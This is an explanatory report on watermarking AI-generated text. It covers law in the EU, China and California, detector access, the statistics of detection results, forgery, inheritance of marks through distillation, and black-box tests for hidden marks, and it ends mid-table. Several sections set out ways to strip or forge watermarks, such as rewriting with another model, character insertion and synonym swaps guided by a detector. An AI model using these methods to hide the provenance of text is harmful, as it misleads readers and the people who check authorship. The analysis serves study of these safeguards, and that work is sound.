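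Article 50(2) requires AI text to be "detectable" but leaves open who must be able to detect it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted as though giving access to selected organisations is enough, at least at first. Constantin criticises this, describing the detection API as what makes the marking obligation meaningful. The criticism is fair with respect to ordinary readers, because the law affects them only if a newspaper or regulator with access runs the check and publishes the result.

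The two companies also differ on geography, with Anthropic marking text for all users and OpenAI limiting the mark by region. Raschka could not see why Anthropic marks everyone's text, since the mark needs no retraining and the company could in principle switch it on only for EU users. A reader answered that the Act also covers providers outside the EU whose output people use inside it, so it may apply to a press release that a New York agency writes with Claude once the release reaches Brussels. Anthropic's own explanation is that it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI presents its regional limit as a chance to learn from real use before going further, but the limit leaves much more text unmarked, including text from non-EU users that ends up in Europe.

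Since 1 September 2025, China has required services that generate text to show a visible notice, either in the text or in the interface around it, and to put a hidden label in the metadata of the files they produce. Both disappear when someone copies a few paragraphs into a new document. The rules encourage providers to put digital watermarks in the content but do not require it. Users can request text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. A Chinese chatbot can therefore comply with Chinese law without leaving a detectable statistical pattern in its wording.

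California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 after a delay, doesn't cover text. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for checking them. The EU does require a mark in text, but the public can't read the marks as companies have implemented them. None of the three legal systems has so far given ordinary people a way to test a paragraph.

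### Open-weight models

The rules work best on companies that run their own models. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained numbers, called weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them. The weights only produce the scores. A separate program draws the tokens, and the schemes described earlier add the watermark at that stage, so whoever runs the program decides whether to include it.

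SynthID-Text is a useful example because its code is public. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes its 2024 release in Transformers, a widely used library for running models. The scheme works as a logits processor, a small function that changes the model's scores for possible next tokens before one is drawn. An operator has to supply a key and add this function to watermark the text, and the model runs exactly as before if the function is left out.

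A developer of open weights that wanted every copy to produce marked text could ship the sampling program with the watermark switched on, but users could edit the program. The program would also have to contain the key, which anyone could extract and use to forge the mark or remove it efficiently. If each operator chose its own private key instead, a checker would need to know which operator to ask. Hugging Face accordingly presents the tool as a way to find out whether text came from "your LLM".

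The developer could try to get round this by training the model to favour marked wording, so that the pattern is in the weights and appears with any sampling program. This makes the pattern harder to remove, but whoever holds the weights can continue the training, and further training on ordinary text tends to remove it gradually. The developer also could not recall the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

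The EU's rule covers systems released under open-source licences, because the Act's exemption for such systems does not extend to Article 50. A European company that builds a writing service on downloaded weights therefore has to mark its output, and regulators can identify and fine it if it doesn't. They are unlikely to be able to enforce the rule against a student or a propagandist who runs the same weights on a private computer.

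The gap also affects text from closed models. Raschka notes that a user can have marked text rephrased by a model that doesn't watermark, and an open-weight model on the user's own machine will always work for this. The result may read worse, because the second model has no way to identify the words that carry the mark and has to change many of them. Because of problems like this, Brookings expects watermarking to help manage content from popular models but to be of limited use where the stakes are high. That seems right, since most people use the default settings of a few big services, and the people with the strongest reasons to hide AI use are the most likely to go elsewhere.

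### The watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI had a working text watermark well before the law required one. Aaronson began his work at the company in 2022, and in August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a tool had been ready for about a year. OpenAI did not release the tool, which was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, according to internal documents seen by the newspaper.

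OpenAI gave several reasons at the time and called getting round the watermark "trivial". The Decoder reported that the detector worked well after small changes such as paraphrasing, but poorly when someone translated the text, had another model rewrite it, or inserted a special character between words and then removed it. The last method works because the inserted characters are part of the context in which the model makes its keyed choices. Once they are removed, the detector recomputes those choices from the wrong context.

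OpenAI was also concerned about people who had done nothing wrong. A watermark might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing, and TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* describes a wider worry about users with benign purposes. Even a low false positive rate produces many mistakes when people run the detector on millions of texts. An update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) adds that the company gave priority to marking images and audio, where it saw greater risk.

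There was also a commercial reason. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a company survey from April 2023 in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. In a separate survey commissioned by OpenAI, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. People may want others' text to be detectable more than their own, which could explain both results. A company acting alone might therefore hesitate to add a watermark even if it believed that watermarking was good for the public.

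The EU rule weakens the commercial objection because it also applies to competitors, but it does not fix the technical problems. In OpenAI's published tests of textGrain, detection was much lower after editing, and the company says the technology is at an early stage. The change between 2024 and 2026 therefore came more from the law than from solving the difficulties OpenAI had described. OpenAI now watermarks the text but restricts the detector because it is still concerned about mistakes.

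### The argument for restricting detectors

The first argument for restricting access is that someone who can query a detector freely can use it as a guide to removing the watermark. The 400-token red-green passage from the earlier example has 260 green tokens, and the threshold is 240. A writer without the detector has to rewrite it without feedback. The share of green tokens in the rewritten part should fall from 65% to the 50% expected by chance. The writer must therefore replace about 134 tokens, a third of the passage, to bring the expected count below the threshold, and even then cannot be sure that it worked.

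A writer whose detector shows the score can try one synonym at a time and keep only the changes that lower it. Each change kept removes at least one green token, so the writer needs at most 21 such changes, about 5% of the passage, to bring the count to 239. If the detector gives only a yes or no, the writer can't see how each swap affects the score but can still tell when the passage is no longer flagged.

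The same method can also forge a watermark, which is the second premise. An unmarked passage of that length has about 200 green tokens. At most 40 successful swaps would raise it to the threshold, and the detector would report a watermark in text that a person wrote. Someone could use this to discredit a journalist or a rival student, or to flood a detector with false cases until people stopped trusting it.

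The last premise is that public access would lead to unfair accusations. OpenAI cited "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" when it kept the textGrain detector off the public web. At the 1% false positive rate used in its published tests, a million essays written without the mark would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Correct results can also lead to unfair treatment. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will hand in fully marked text, because Claude chooses every word of the translation, even though the ideas and argument are the student's own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar worry about press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate a draft. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, reports a fear that the mark will become a "scarlet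 letter" for anyone who uses AI, but argues that it does not work that way.

If all three premises hold, a company should keep the detector from the general public, but they are a much weaker reason to keep the scheme secret. Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, says that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Published watermark schemes fit this principle. Anyone can read how SynthID-Text works, but without the key they can't compute which tokens it favours. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes in the statistics, such as the miscounted repeats that once inflated false positive rates. Google has published its scheme and OpenAI intends to, which suggests that neither company relies on keeping its scheme secret. Anthropic has not explained why it withholds its context length and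 masking rules.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle the dispute over detectors, however, because a detector uses the key for anyone who queries it, so each answer reveals a little about which wordings the key favours. Researchers have proposed schemes that would let the public detect a mark without being able to create one, but Google's and Anthropic's marks are not of that type.

A better reply to the evasion premise is that evaders already have easier methods. A second model can rewrite the whole passage in a few seconds, so nobody needs to test 21 synonyms. A public detector would help evaders somewhat by confirming that the rewrite had worked, but keeping it private does not stop them from using this method. Forgers don't need the key or the detector either. They can get marked text by asking Claude to write it, or have Claude rewrite someone else's article and present the result as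 the original.

The premise about unfair accusations is stronger, but restricting access only partly addresses the problem. Educational organisations can apply for Anthropic's detector, so a university could accuse a student on the basis of a test that the student can't repeat, run on earlier drafts or show to an independent expert. Public access would lead to more accusations, but it would also give the accused a way to respond. Rules on how institutions may use a result would reduce the danger more directly than limits on who can get one. Restriction may also lead teachers back to passive detectors, which anyone can use. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* records academics asking whether the new mark meant that Turnitin, a plagiarism and AI checker common in universities, would finally work. The mark doesn't achieve this by itself, because Anthropic says that AI detection companies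 do not have its key.

Critics of restricting access to detectors also argue that a watermark informs nobody if readers can't check for it, since they can't distinguish a marked article from an unmarked one. This is overstated, because a fact-checker with access can test a suspicious article and tell the public. But that only helps with texts that attract a fact-checker's attention, and does little for an editor with a doubtful submission or a parent with a school essay.

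Google's public detector for media other than text could be the model for a compromise. Rijo reports that users must sign in, face daily limits and may not check files in bulk, and that the site keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. A text detector could have the same restrictions, require a minimum length and give a coarse answer instead of a score. Our hypothetical writer would then have much more trouble testing synonyms one by one, while a student could still check a single essay. OpenAI would reply that text is a harder case than images because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited". That is a good reason to attach strong warnings to the result and refuse an answer on short passages, but a weaker reason to deny the check to people whose writing is in question.

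## What a positive or negative result shows

A positive result from a watermark detector is usually good evidence that a watermarked model produced some of the wording. A negative result is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text, and it can be worthless, mainly because so much AI text carries no watermark that the detector can read.

### The premises behind a negative result

Anyone who concludes that no AI wrote a text because a detector found no watermark is relying on four premises:

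1. The AI model that might have written the text marks its output.
2. The detector looks for that model's mark, with the right key.
3. The text is long enough, and its wording free enough, for the mark to show.
4. Nobody has edited the text enough to weaken the mark.

If a student in Toronto gets an essay from ChatGPT, the text has no watermark by default, and OpenAI's detector correctly finds none. An essay from Claude has a watermark, but OpenAI's detector can't read it without Anthropic's key.

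Some marked text is too predictable for its watermark to be detected. Almost every writer, human or machine, continues "The quick brown fox jumps over the" with "lazy dog", and a programmer and a model will often write the same line of code to add up a list of numbers. A longer text helps only if it contains enough places where the model could plausibly have chosen different tokens. In Aaronson's scheme, a choice between two equally likely tokens adds 0.5 to the expected score. For the average score to reach the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, a 400-token text needs about 95 such choices, or a quarter of its tokens. A 200-token text needs about 70, or a third.

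Editing can remove a watermark that was originally strong enough to detect. If a student replaces every fourth word of a watermarked essay with a synonym, the detector will usually return a negative result, as OpenAI found in its tests.

OpenAI gives a similar warning to users of its public checker for images and audio. The checker may find no signal in a file because the file was made before the signals were introduced, came from a product that doesn't add them, or lost them in editing. An audio clip may also be too short for the checker to detect a signal.

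### How coverage changes the probabilities

The premises about marking and keys combine into one number, coverage (c), which is the share of AI-written texts of the kind in question that were generated with a mark this detector can read. The premises about wording and editing determine the detection rate (p). The false positive rate is α.

Suppose a checker has 1,000 essays by AI and 1,000 by people, so that the probability of AI authorship is 50% before any test. Let p = 0.8 and α = 0.01, which match OpenAI's results for short passages on psychology, and let c = 0.3. Of the 1,000 AI essays, 300 carry a readable mark, and the detector catches 240 of them. To this detector the other 700 are no different from human writing, so it flags 1% of them, or 7, by chance. It therefore flags 247 AI essays in total, or 24.7%. The general formula is:

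P(positive | AI) = cp + (1 − c)α

The detector also flags 10 of the human essays, so 247 of its 257 positive results (96%) come from AI essays. Of its 1,743 negative results, 753 (43%) come from AI essays. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of AI authorship only from 50% to 43%.

| Coverage | Share of AI texts flagged | Probability of AI after a negative result | Probability of AI after a positive result |
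|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 80% | 17% | 99% |
| c = 0.3 | 24.7% | 43% | 96% |
| c = 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the detector can't read the watermark of any model that might have written the essay. Neither a positive nor a negative result then changes the probability that AI wrote the essay, however accurate the detector is on its own company's text.

Low coverage weakens negative results much more than positive ones. A positive result multiplies the odds of AI authorship (1 to 1 when the probability is 50%) by 1 + c(p − α)/α, here 1 + 79c. A negative result multiplies them by 1 − c(p − α)/(1 − α), or about 1 − 0.8c. With c = 0.1, a positive result still raises the odds almost ninefold, while a negative result lowers them by only 8%. This is because a detector rarely finds a mark by chance in unmarked text, but unless coverage is high, it often finds no mark in AI text as well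 as in human text.

A better detector can't fix this. With c = 0.3, 70% of the AI essays have no mark to find, so even a detector that caught every marked text and never raised a false alarm would leave a 41% probability of AI authorship after a negative result. *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), from the French AI company Mistral, introduces a new watermark and detector and reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a 95% detection rate and the same coverage, the probability after a negative result would be 42%. A positive result would be much stronger evidence, since false alarms would be ten times rarer.

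The starting probability matters too, and 50% is high for many uses. An editor might believe that AI wrote only 1% of a magazine's 10,000 submissions. With c = 0.3, the detector would flag about 25 of the 100 AI submissions and 99 of the 9,900 human ones. A positive result would then mean only a 20% chance that AI wrote the piece, so an editor who rejected every flagged submission would mostly reject people's work.

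These figures are the same for every positive result, because OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. A score would be more informative, because it would separate weak positives from strong ones. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for marked and unmarked text. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.01, a score just above the threshold is about 10 times as likely for marked text as for unmarked text. A score six standard deviations above the average for unmarked text is more than a million times as likely.

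### When coverage is unknown

Checkers seldom know c, but they can often estimate it from its parts. A teacher with access to OpenAI's detector might think there is a 60% chance that an AI-written essay came from ChatGPT. Not all ChatGPT text carries the watermark, so the teacher might put the chance that a ChatGPT essay has it at 50%. The detector can't read watermarks from other tools, so they add nothing to the estimate, which is c = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

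For a single text, a teacher who is unsure of c can use the average of its possible values, because P(positive | AI) is linear in c. If c is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, the probability of AI authorship is the same as if c were 0.3. Calculating that probability for a low and a high value of c still shows how much it depends on the guess. As c rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the probability rises from 90% to 98% after a positive result and falls from 48% to 34% after a negative one. A teacher who can't narrow this range should still take a positive result seriously, but learns little from a negative one.

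The relevant coverage, c, may be much lower than market share among people who want to hide their use of AI. If c is 0.05 for this group, a negative result reduces a 50% suspicion of AI use to 49%.

After one negative result, testing more of the same student's work may not settle whether AI wrote it. Suppose a teacher suspects that AI wrote either all ten of a student's essays or none of them, that the student would have used the same tool each time, and that there is a 30% chance that the detector can read that tool's mark. If all ten results are negative, then either AI didn't write the essays or the detector almost certainly can't read the tool's mark. The probability of AI authorship is then 41%, compared with 43% after one negative result. Someone who treated the ten results as independent would calculate 6% and clear the student without enough evidence.

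A university can't work out coverage from its own results either. If AI wrote a share s of all essays, the detector should flag a share α + sc(p − α) of them. Suppose it flags 5%. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.01, the product sc must be about 5%. That could mean AI wrote 5% of the essays and every AI essay carried a readable mark, or AI wrote half of them and only one in ten of those did. The university needs information from outside the detector to tell these cases apart, such as an anonymous survey of which tools students use. A newspaper that reported the 5% as the rate of AI use would be assuming, without evidence, that every AI essay carried a readable mark.

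### Length, subject and editing in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's tests of textGrain show how far p can move for a mark that a large provider uses. Unlike Aaronson's scheme, textGrain leaves part of each choice to real chance. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), a Chinese AI news article, explains it with an example from the technical report. After "The morning was", the model gives "warm" a probability of 30%, "cold" 25% and four other words the rest. The key sorts the six words into three blocks and picks one of several tables of adjusted probabilities for the blocks. The chosen table raises the block containing "cold" and "sunny" from 35% to 69% and lowers the block containing "warm" and "calm" from 40% to 4%. The software then draws a block at random using these probabilities, and a word within it, so "cold" has a 49% chance and "warm" 3%.

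Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its original probability. The entropy budget is a setting that limits the average share of the model's randomness that the key may determine. A larger budget makes the watermark stronger but the answers less varied when the same user repeats a question. OpenAI has therefore accepted a somewhat less detectable watermark to keep answers varied.

OpenAI set its detector to a target false positive rate of 1%. In text on psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 150 and 300 words, by Rijo's conversion). If every passage carried an equally strong signal per token, doubling the length should have raised detection to about 98%. The lower figure suggests that some passages allowed so little choice of wording that the extra length didn't make up for it. Under the same assumption, the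 detector would catch a little under half of passages of 100 tokens, the length of a substantial paragraph, although OpenAI's published figures don't include that length.

OpenAI describes detection as "substantially lower" for mathematics but gives no percentages in its text. Detection should also be lower for much of the program code that Codex writes. The English figures may not describe other languages well either, and many ChatGPT users in the EU write in those languages. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain report, told the newspaper *China Science Daily* that settings tuned on English can't simply carry over to Chinese, because its vocabulary and statistics differ, and that the entropy budget needs retuning (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*).

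OpenAI also tested the detector on edited text, using 400-token passages. It found the mark in 92% of the unedited passages, in 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words and in 17% after they replaced 25%. Both 樊 and iMagazine's *OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026), a Polish news report, give these figures. The unedited rate is slightly below the 95% for psychology, so OpenAI probably used a different set of passages.

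The table gives the probability of AI authorship after a negative result for each of these detection rates, again with a prior probability of 50% and α = 0.01.

| Passage | Detection rate | After a negative result, c = 1 | After a negative result, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | 80% | 17% | 43% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | 95% | 5% | 42% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% | 7% | 42% |
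| Editing test, 10% of words replaced | 66% | 26% | 45% |
| Editing test, 25% of words replaced | 17% | 46% | 49% |

Even if every AI model used OpenAI's mark (c = 1), a negative result on text with a quarter of its words replaced would leave a 46% chance that AI wrote it. A positive result on the same text would still be strong evidence, with a 94% chance that AI wrote it, because editing doesn't make false alarms more common. When coverage is only 0.3, the last column hardly changes from row to row, because low coverage limits the value of a negative result so much that length and editing make little difference.

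The detection rate's steep fall from 92% to 17% is partly due to the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 92% detection rate means that the average unedited passage scored about 3.7 standard deviations above chance, and a positive result requires 2.3. Replacing 10% of the words lowered the average to about 2.7, and replacing 25% lowered it to 1.4. Replacing a quarter of the words therefore removed nearly two thirds of the signal, as one would expect if each replacement also spoils the calculation for the tokens that follow it.

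The location of the edits therefore also matters. If someone rewrote only one continuous quarter of the passage, the average score would fall to about 2.8, and the detector would still catch about 68% of such passages. Rewriting only the introduction is an edit of this kind, whereas changing scattered words throughout is closer to OpenAI's test. In that test, two thirds of passages remained detectable after a change to one word in ten, and proofreading usually changes fewer words than that, so the results don't support iMagazine's conclusion that ordinary proofreading completely neutralises the mark. OpenAI's own conclusion, that strong results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use", is better supported.

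Editing harms detection most when the original wording was predictable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study how much of a watermark must survive for any test to find it. For a text of n tokens, they assume that the share of tokens that still depend on the key shrinks as n^(−a), and that the total probability of all words except the most likely one shrinks as n^(−b). As texts grow longer, textGrain can be detected if a + b < 1/2. Aaronson's scheme can be detected if 2a + b < 1, which is easier to meet whenever b is above zero.

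In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely word always has a probability of about 97.5% (b = 0.4), Aaronson's mark would be detectable if about 6% of the tokens still carried it, while textGrain would need about 40%. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors, which the theory doesn't fix. When the wording is free and b is close to zero, the two schemes need about the same share. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's disadvantage to its use of a small fixed number of probability tables, and show that a scheme can preserve just as much randomness without this disadvantage.

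One proposed detector uses the same token scores as OpenAI's. In theory, when a fixed share of the watermark survives, the proposed detector's rate of missed texts falls faster than that of OpenAI's as texts get longer. The same text could therefore test negative today and positive under a later detector, so a record of a negative result should include the detector's version and date.

Earlier results on human editing were more encouraging. In 2023, the red-green scheme's developers tested it on marked passages that people had rewritten. After heavy paraphrasing, their detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the mark, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. People who paraphrase tend to keep short runs of the original wording, and these add up over a long text. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, since the schemes and models differ and 800 tokens is twice the length that OpenAI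 tested. It suggests that a mark could survive in a paraphrased report of several pages. In a paraphrased one-page essay, which is much closer to the length OpenAI tested, the mark often won't survive.

### Marks on text that a person wrote

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson attributes "high statistical confidence" to watermarks. That confidence applies to the link between the wording and the key, and doesn't automatically extend to the claim that AI wrote the text in the sense a teacher or editor means.

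The most common exception is probably human writing that a marked model has polished. When a student pastes in an essay and asks for smoother English, the model generates the whole revised text, including the sentences it leaves unchanged. It marks the sentences it rewrites as it would any other text, but leaves almost no mark on those it copies because it has almost no choice of words there. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a briefing from the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that the signal grows with the amount of rewriting and that a detector could flag a passage that is mostly human.

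Under the red-green scheme, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate in a 400-token essay with γ = 0.5 is 224 green tokens. Suppose 65% of the tokens the model chooses freely are green, against 50% of those it copies from a student's draft. If it rewrites 100 tokens and copies 300, the expected count is 215, and the detector will usually not flag the essay. If it rewrites 200, the expected count is 230, and the detector will usually flag the essay, although half of the wording and possibly all of the argument came from the student.

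樊 reports that polishing a sentence or two is enough to put OpenAI's mark into a text. The mark does enter the text when those sentences are generated, but the detector will seldom find it in so short a passage. Students who ask for extensive help with language are most at risk of a misleading positive.

The earlier calculation took α as the probability of a positive result for human writing, which holds only if no marked model has touched the text. If a share h of human essays has gone through a marked model and is as detectable as fully generated text, the formula for human writing becomes the same as the one for AI text:

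P(positive | human) = hp + (1 − h)α

With p = 0.8, α = 0.01 and c = 0.3, the probability of AI authorship after a positive result was 96%. If marked models have heavily polished a share h = 0.1 of human essays, it falls to 74%. If h reaches 0.3, the same as c, a positive result leaves it at 50%, because the mark is then as common on human essays as on AI essays. Lowering the detector's false positive rate would not help, because nearly all the positive results on human essays come from real marks. A positive result therefore shows less about authorship as more people edit with marked models, although higher coverage makes a negative result more informative.

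Quotation can have the same effect. A journalist who writes about chatbots may quote a long answer from one, which brings the watermark into the article. Suppose the quotation is the 400-token red-green passage from the earlier sections, with 60 more green tokens than expected. That surplus gives z = 3.8 in an article of 1,000 tokens, above the 1% threshold of 2.3, but only z = 1.9 in an article of 4,000 tokens, which the detector would not flag. A student could hide a generated page in a long dissertation in the same way if the university tests only the document as a whole.

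Sander and colleagues' TextSeal detector searches a document for watermarked stretches and tests them separately, correcting for the number it tries. It could still detect the watermark with confidence when only a tenth of the document was marked. A result of this kind is much more useful to an editor, who can see whether the watermarked text is inside quotation marks. It still can't show whether the model wrote a marked paragraph from scratch or rewrote a person's draft. Li made the same point about textGrain, whose detector has no information about which ideas in the text matter or whose they are.

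According to 樊, OpenAI similarly says that a result from its detector doesn't show how much of a text is AI-written, who holds the copyright or bears legal responsibility, or whether the text is true. Misconduct also depends on the rules the writer was under, which the text doesn't show. If one course forbids AI and another lets students use it to correct their English, the same positive result on the same essay could indicate cheating in the first course and permitted help in the second. 樊 recommends treating a positive result only as a reason for a person to look further, which seems right for any institution that could punish someone because of it.

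### Forged marks

A forged watermark is one added to a text to mislead people about where the text came from. If a forger has a watermarked model rewrite someone else's work, the detector will correctly detect the watermark, but the statistics can't distinguish the rewrite from ordinary generated text.

A forger can also start with real marked output and change what it means. A mark that survives light editing will also survive someone inserting "not" into a sentence or changing a name or a dose. In the 400-token passage with 260 green tokens, changing three tokens disturbs at most six scores if each token's score depends on one preceding token, and lowers the expected green count by about one. The detector would still report the watermark with near certainty. Someone could use this to attribute a dangerous medical instruction to a company's model when the model had given a safe one. Making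 the mark more robust to editing would make this kind of forgery easier. A watermark can show that most of the wording came from a model, but unlike a cryptographic signature on a file, it can't certify that the text is unaltered.

Forgery changes the probabilities in the same way as polishing, since it adds marks to human writing. If 2% of the human texts in question carry a forged mark that the detector will find, then with c = 0.3 a positive result gives an 89% probability of AI authorship instead of 96%. For ordinary coursework, 2% is probably far too high, because few people have a reason to frame a particular student. The motive is stronger in a dispute over a leaked memo or a politician's speech. If 20% of the human texts carry such a mark, the probability falls to 54%, so a positive result barely changes what the checker believed before.

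### Marks inherited through training

A watermark can also appear in text from a model whose operator never added one. Companies often train one model on the outputs of another, a process called distillation. Sander and colleagues report that a model trained on watermarked text inherits a detectable trace of the watermark, a property they call radioactivity.

If a short sequence of tokens appears many times in the training data, the new model learns the key's bias toward certain next words just as it would learn a real pattern in the language. Its own text then agrees with the key slightly more often than chance would produce, even though the model never had the key. It learns no such bias for sequences that were rare or absent in training, so the inherited trace should usually be much weaker than the original watermark.

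How much this matters depends on how much text is tested. Suppose that 51% of the new model's tokens are green under the original company's key, where chance would give 50%. In a 400-token essay, the expected surplus is four green tokens, or 0.4 standard deviations. The detector would flag a little under 3% of such essays, up from 1%. In 100,000 tokens of the model's output, the expected surplus is 1,000 green tokens, or more than six standard deviations. A company that can collect thousands of answers from a rival's model can therefore easily find a faint trace, and Sander and colleagues present this as a way to detect unauthorised distillation.

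A positive result for an individual essay could in principle come from a distilled model rather than from a model run by the company whose key matched. This matters little to a checker who only wants to know whether AI was involved, since both are AI models. It matters more when someone uses the result to name the product, for instance to accuse a student of using ChatGPT or to hold OpenAI responsible for a text. Marked text published online can also enter the training data of later models, so such traces may become more common even if no company tries to copy another.

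## Testing for a watermark without its key

Someone without the key may want to know whether a model watermarks its output, or whether a particular passage has a watermark. A researcher can test a model by sending it thousands of prompts, chosen so that a watermark would leave a pattern in the answers. This is a black-box test because it uses only the model's outputs, not the key or the model's internals. A teacher with one suspicious essay can't run this test, because nobody can sample the essay again.

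A model test can still help the teacher estimate coverage. If a test showed that ChatGPT was watermarking text for users in Paris, the teacher could raise c for essays written there. The test would not show whether any particular essay came from ChatGPT.

### Tests for three families of schemes

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for each of three families of watermarking schemes. The tests are designed for someone who sees only the model's text and cannot change settings such as the temperature.

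A red-green scheme creates a bias that depends only on the last few tokens. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The run of digits is at least as long as the scheme's context, so the digits alone determine which fruits are green. A model without a watermark may prefer plums, but that preference should not change much when the digits change to 7777.

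Suppose an unmarked model would choose each fruit 25% of the time and the scheme uses a bonus of δ = 2. The probability of "plums" rises to 71% if it is the only green fruit after 3333, and falls to 4% if it is the only red one after 7777. The same shifts appear whether the sentence begins "I bought" or "I ate".

The test combines ten sentence openings with nine digits and sends each of the 90 prompts 100 times, or 9,000 queries in all. It then proceeds as follows:

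1. For each prompt, the tester computes the share p of answers that name the model's favourite fruit and converts it to ln(p/(1−p)). On this scale, the two shifts in the example are exactly +2 and −2.
2. The tester arranges the 90 values in a grid, with a row for each opening and a column for each digit, and flags values that lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the middle of their row.
3. For each column, the tester counts the high flags and the low flags and keeps the larger count. The test statistic is the largest column count minus the smallest. With a watermark it can approach 10, because some digits shift the choice for every opening and others for none.
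4. The tester shuffles the 90 values 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled grids that score at least as high as the real one.

In a fixed-sampling scheme, the key is a long list of random numbers. The software starts each answer at a random point in the list, and from there the list determines every token. A list with 256 starting points can therefore produce at most 256 different answers to a prompt. The tester sends "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the different answers of 50 tokens. An unmarked model should give almost 1,000. With k starting points and n queries, the expected number of different answers is k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ), which is about 251 for 256 starting points and 791 for 2,048. The Mann–Whitney U test, a rank test, then compares the growth in different answers with the straight line expected from an unmarked model.

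Cache-augmented schemes record the contexts they have used across requests and sample without the watermark when a context recurs. This lets a tester obtain both marked and unmarked answers to the same question. The tester sends the same prompt many times, asking the model to repeat a long random string and then pick one of two fruits. The first answer puts the string in the cache, so the next 75 answers show how often the model picks each fruit without the watermark. The tester then collects 75 more with the cache empty each time, by waiting for it to clear or by switching accounts, and compares the two batches with Fisher's exact test. If one fruit appears in 38 answers in the first batch and in all 75 in the second, chance is not a plausible explanation.

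The table shows how the tests performed on open models that Gloaguen and colleagues had watermarked themselves. A p-value below 5% counted as a detection. The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4o prices from November 2024.

| Family | Queries | Cost | Detection rate | False positive rate on unmarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 9,000 | Under $3 | 94% or more in 43 of 48 combinations of model and settings | 0–5% |
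| Fixed-sampling | 1,000 | About $0.30 | 100% | 0–10% |
| Cache-augmented | 150 | About $0.10 | 56–100% | 1–10% |

In the other five red-green combinations, the detection rates were 82%, 64%, 54% and, for two settings on the model Qwen2-7B, zero. The red-green row leaves out a seventh model, Yi1.5-9B, because its published results inconsistently include detections at the 1% level that are missing at the looser 5% level.

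Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to hide the watermarks from their own tests. The red-green test still worked when the software left every second answer unmarked or chose among three keys at random. The fixed-sampling test was easier to defeat. It no longer detected the watermark with 2,048 starting points (p = 0.65) when the software ignored the key for a random 5% of tokens. At that rate, a 50-token answer has an 8% chance of following the key throughout, so few answers repeat exactly.

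SynthID-Text has no red or green list, but with a fixed key it creates a similar bias. The red-green test detected it easily in Gemma-7B, an open Google model, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. However, the run of digits had to be exactly as long as the scheme's context. A longer run triggers repeated-context masking, which switches the watermark off when a context repeats. If the context is four tokens and each digit is one token, then after 33333 the last four tokens are the same as the four before the final 3, so the next token, which the test measures, is not watermarked.

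### Results on commercial models

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through their APIs. None found a watermark, and the lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. A later test of the Gemini 1.5 Flash API found no SynthID-Text either, which matched Google's statements at the time. These results don't show whether current models are watermarked, because Anthropic and OpenAI started marking text about two years later and Google now marks text from its API.

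In September 2026, Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1, a model with a declared watermark. The published red-green test found no watermark in any of ten configurations. With similar numbers of samples, the same test detected SynthID-Text on a small open model.

The test may have failed because the model copies the sentence with the digits from the prompt before choosing a fruit. If the provider's software counts contexts in the prompt as already used, masking switches the watermark off for that choice. Desyatirikov built this variant on Qwen2.5-3B, and the test statistic fell from 9 to 1, the same as for the unmarked model, while the watermark stayed active elsewhere in the text. A provider could reasonably do this to avoid marking text that a user pasted in and asked the model to copy. But nobody outside Anthropic has established that Claude works this way.

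A test can avoid this kind of masking only if the digits first appear in the model's answer. Desyatirikov first described them in words, asking for a number such as twelve copies of the digit 3. This gave a false positive on an unmarked open model, because naming a digit affected which fruit the model chose. The next version asked for two lines and compared second lines that reused the number from the first line, where masking should apply, with second lines that had a new number. It worked on the open model but flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no text watermark at the time. The wording of the request had already changed the first choice of fruit. Fable 5.1 began with bananas in 42% of answers to one version of the request and 13% to the other.

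The final version shows the model one of nine 40-digit numbers that differ only in the last digit. The digits are separated by spaces, and the prompt asks the model to write the number without spaces before choosing a fruit. The table gives the largest effect of the last digit on the average share of answers naming a model's most common fruit.

| Model | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
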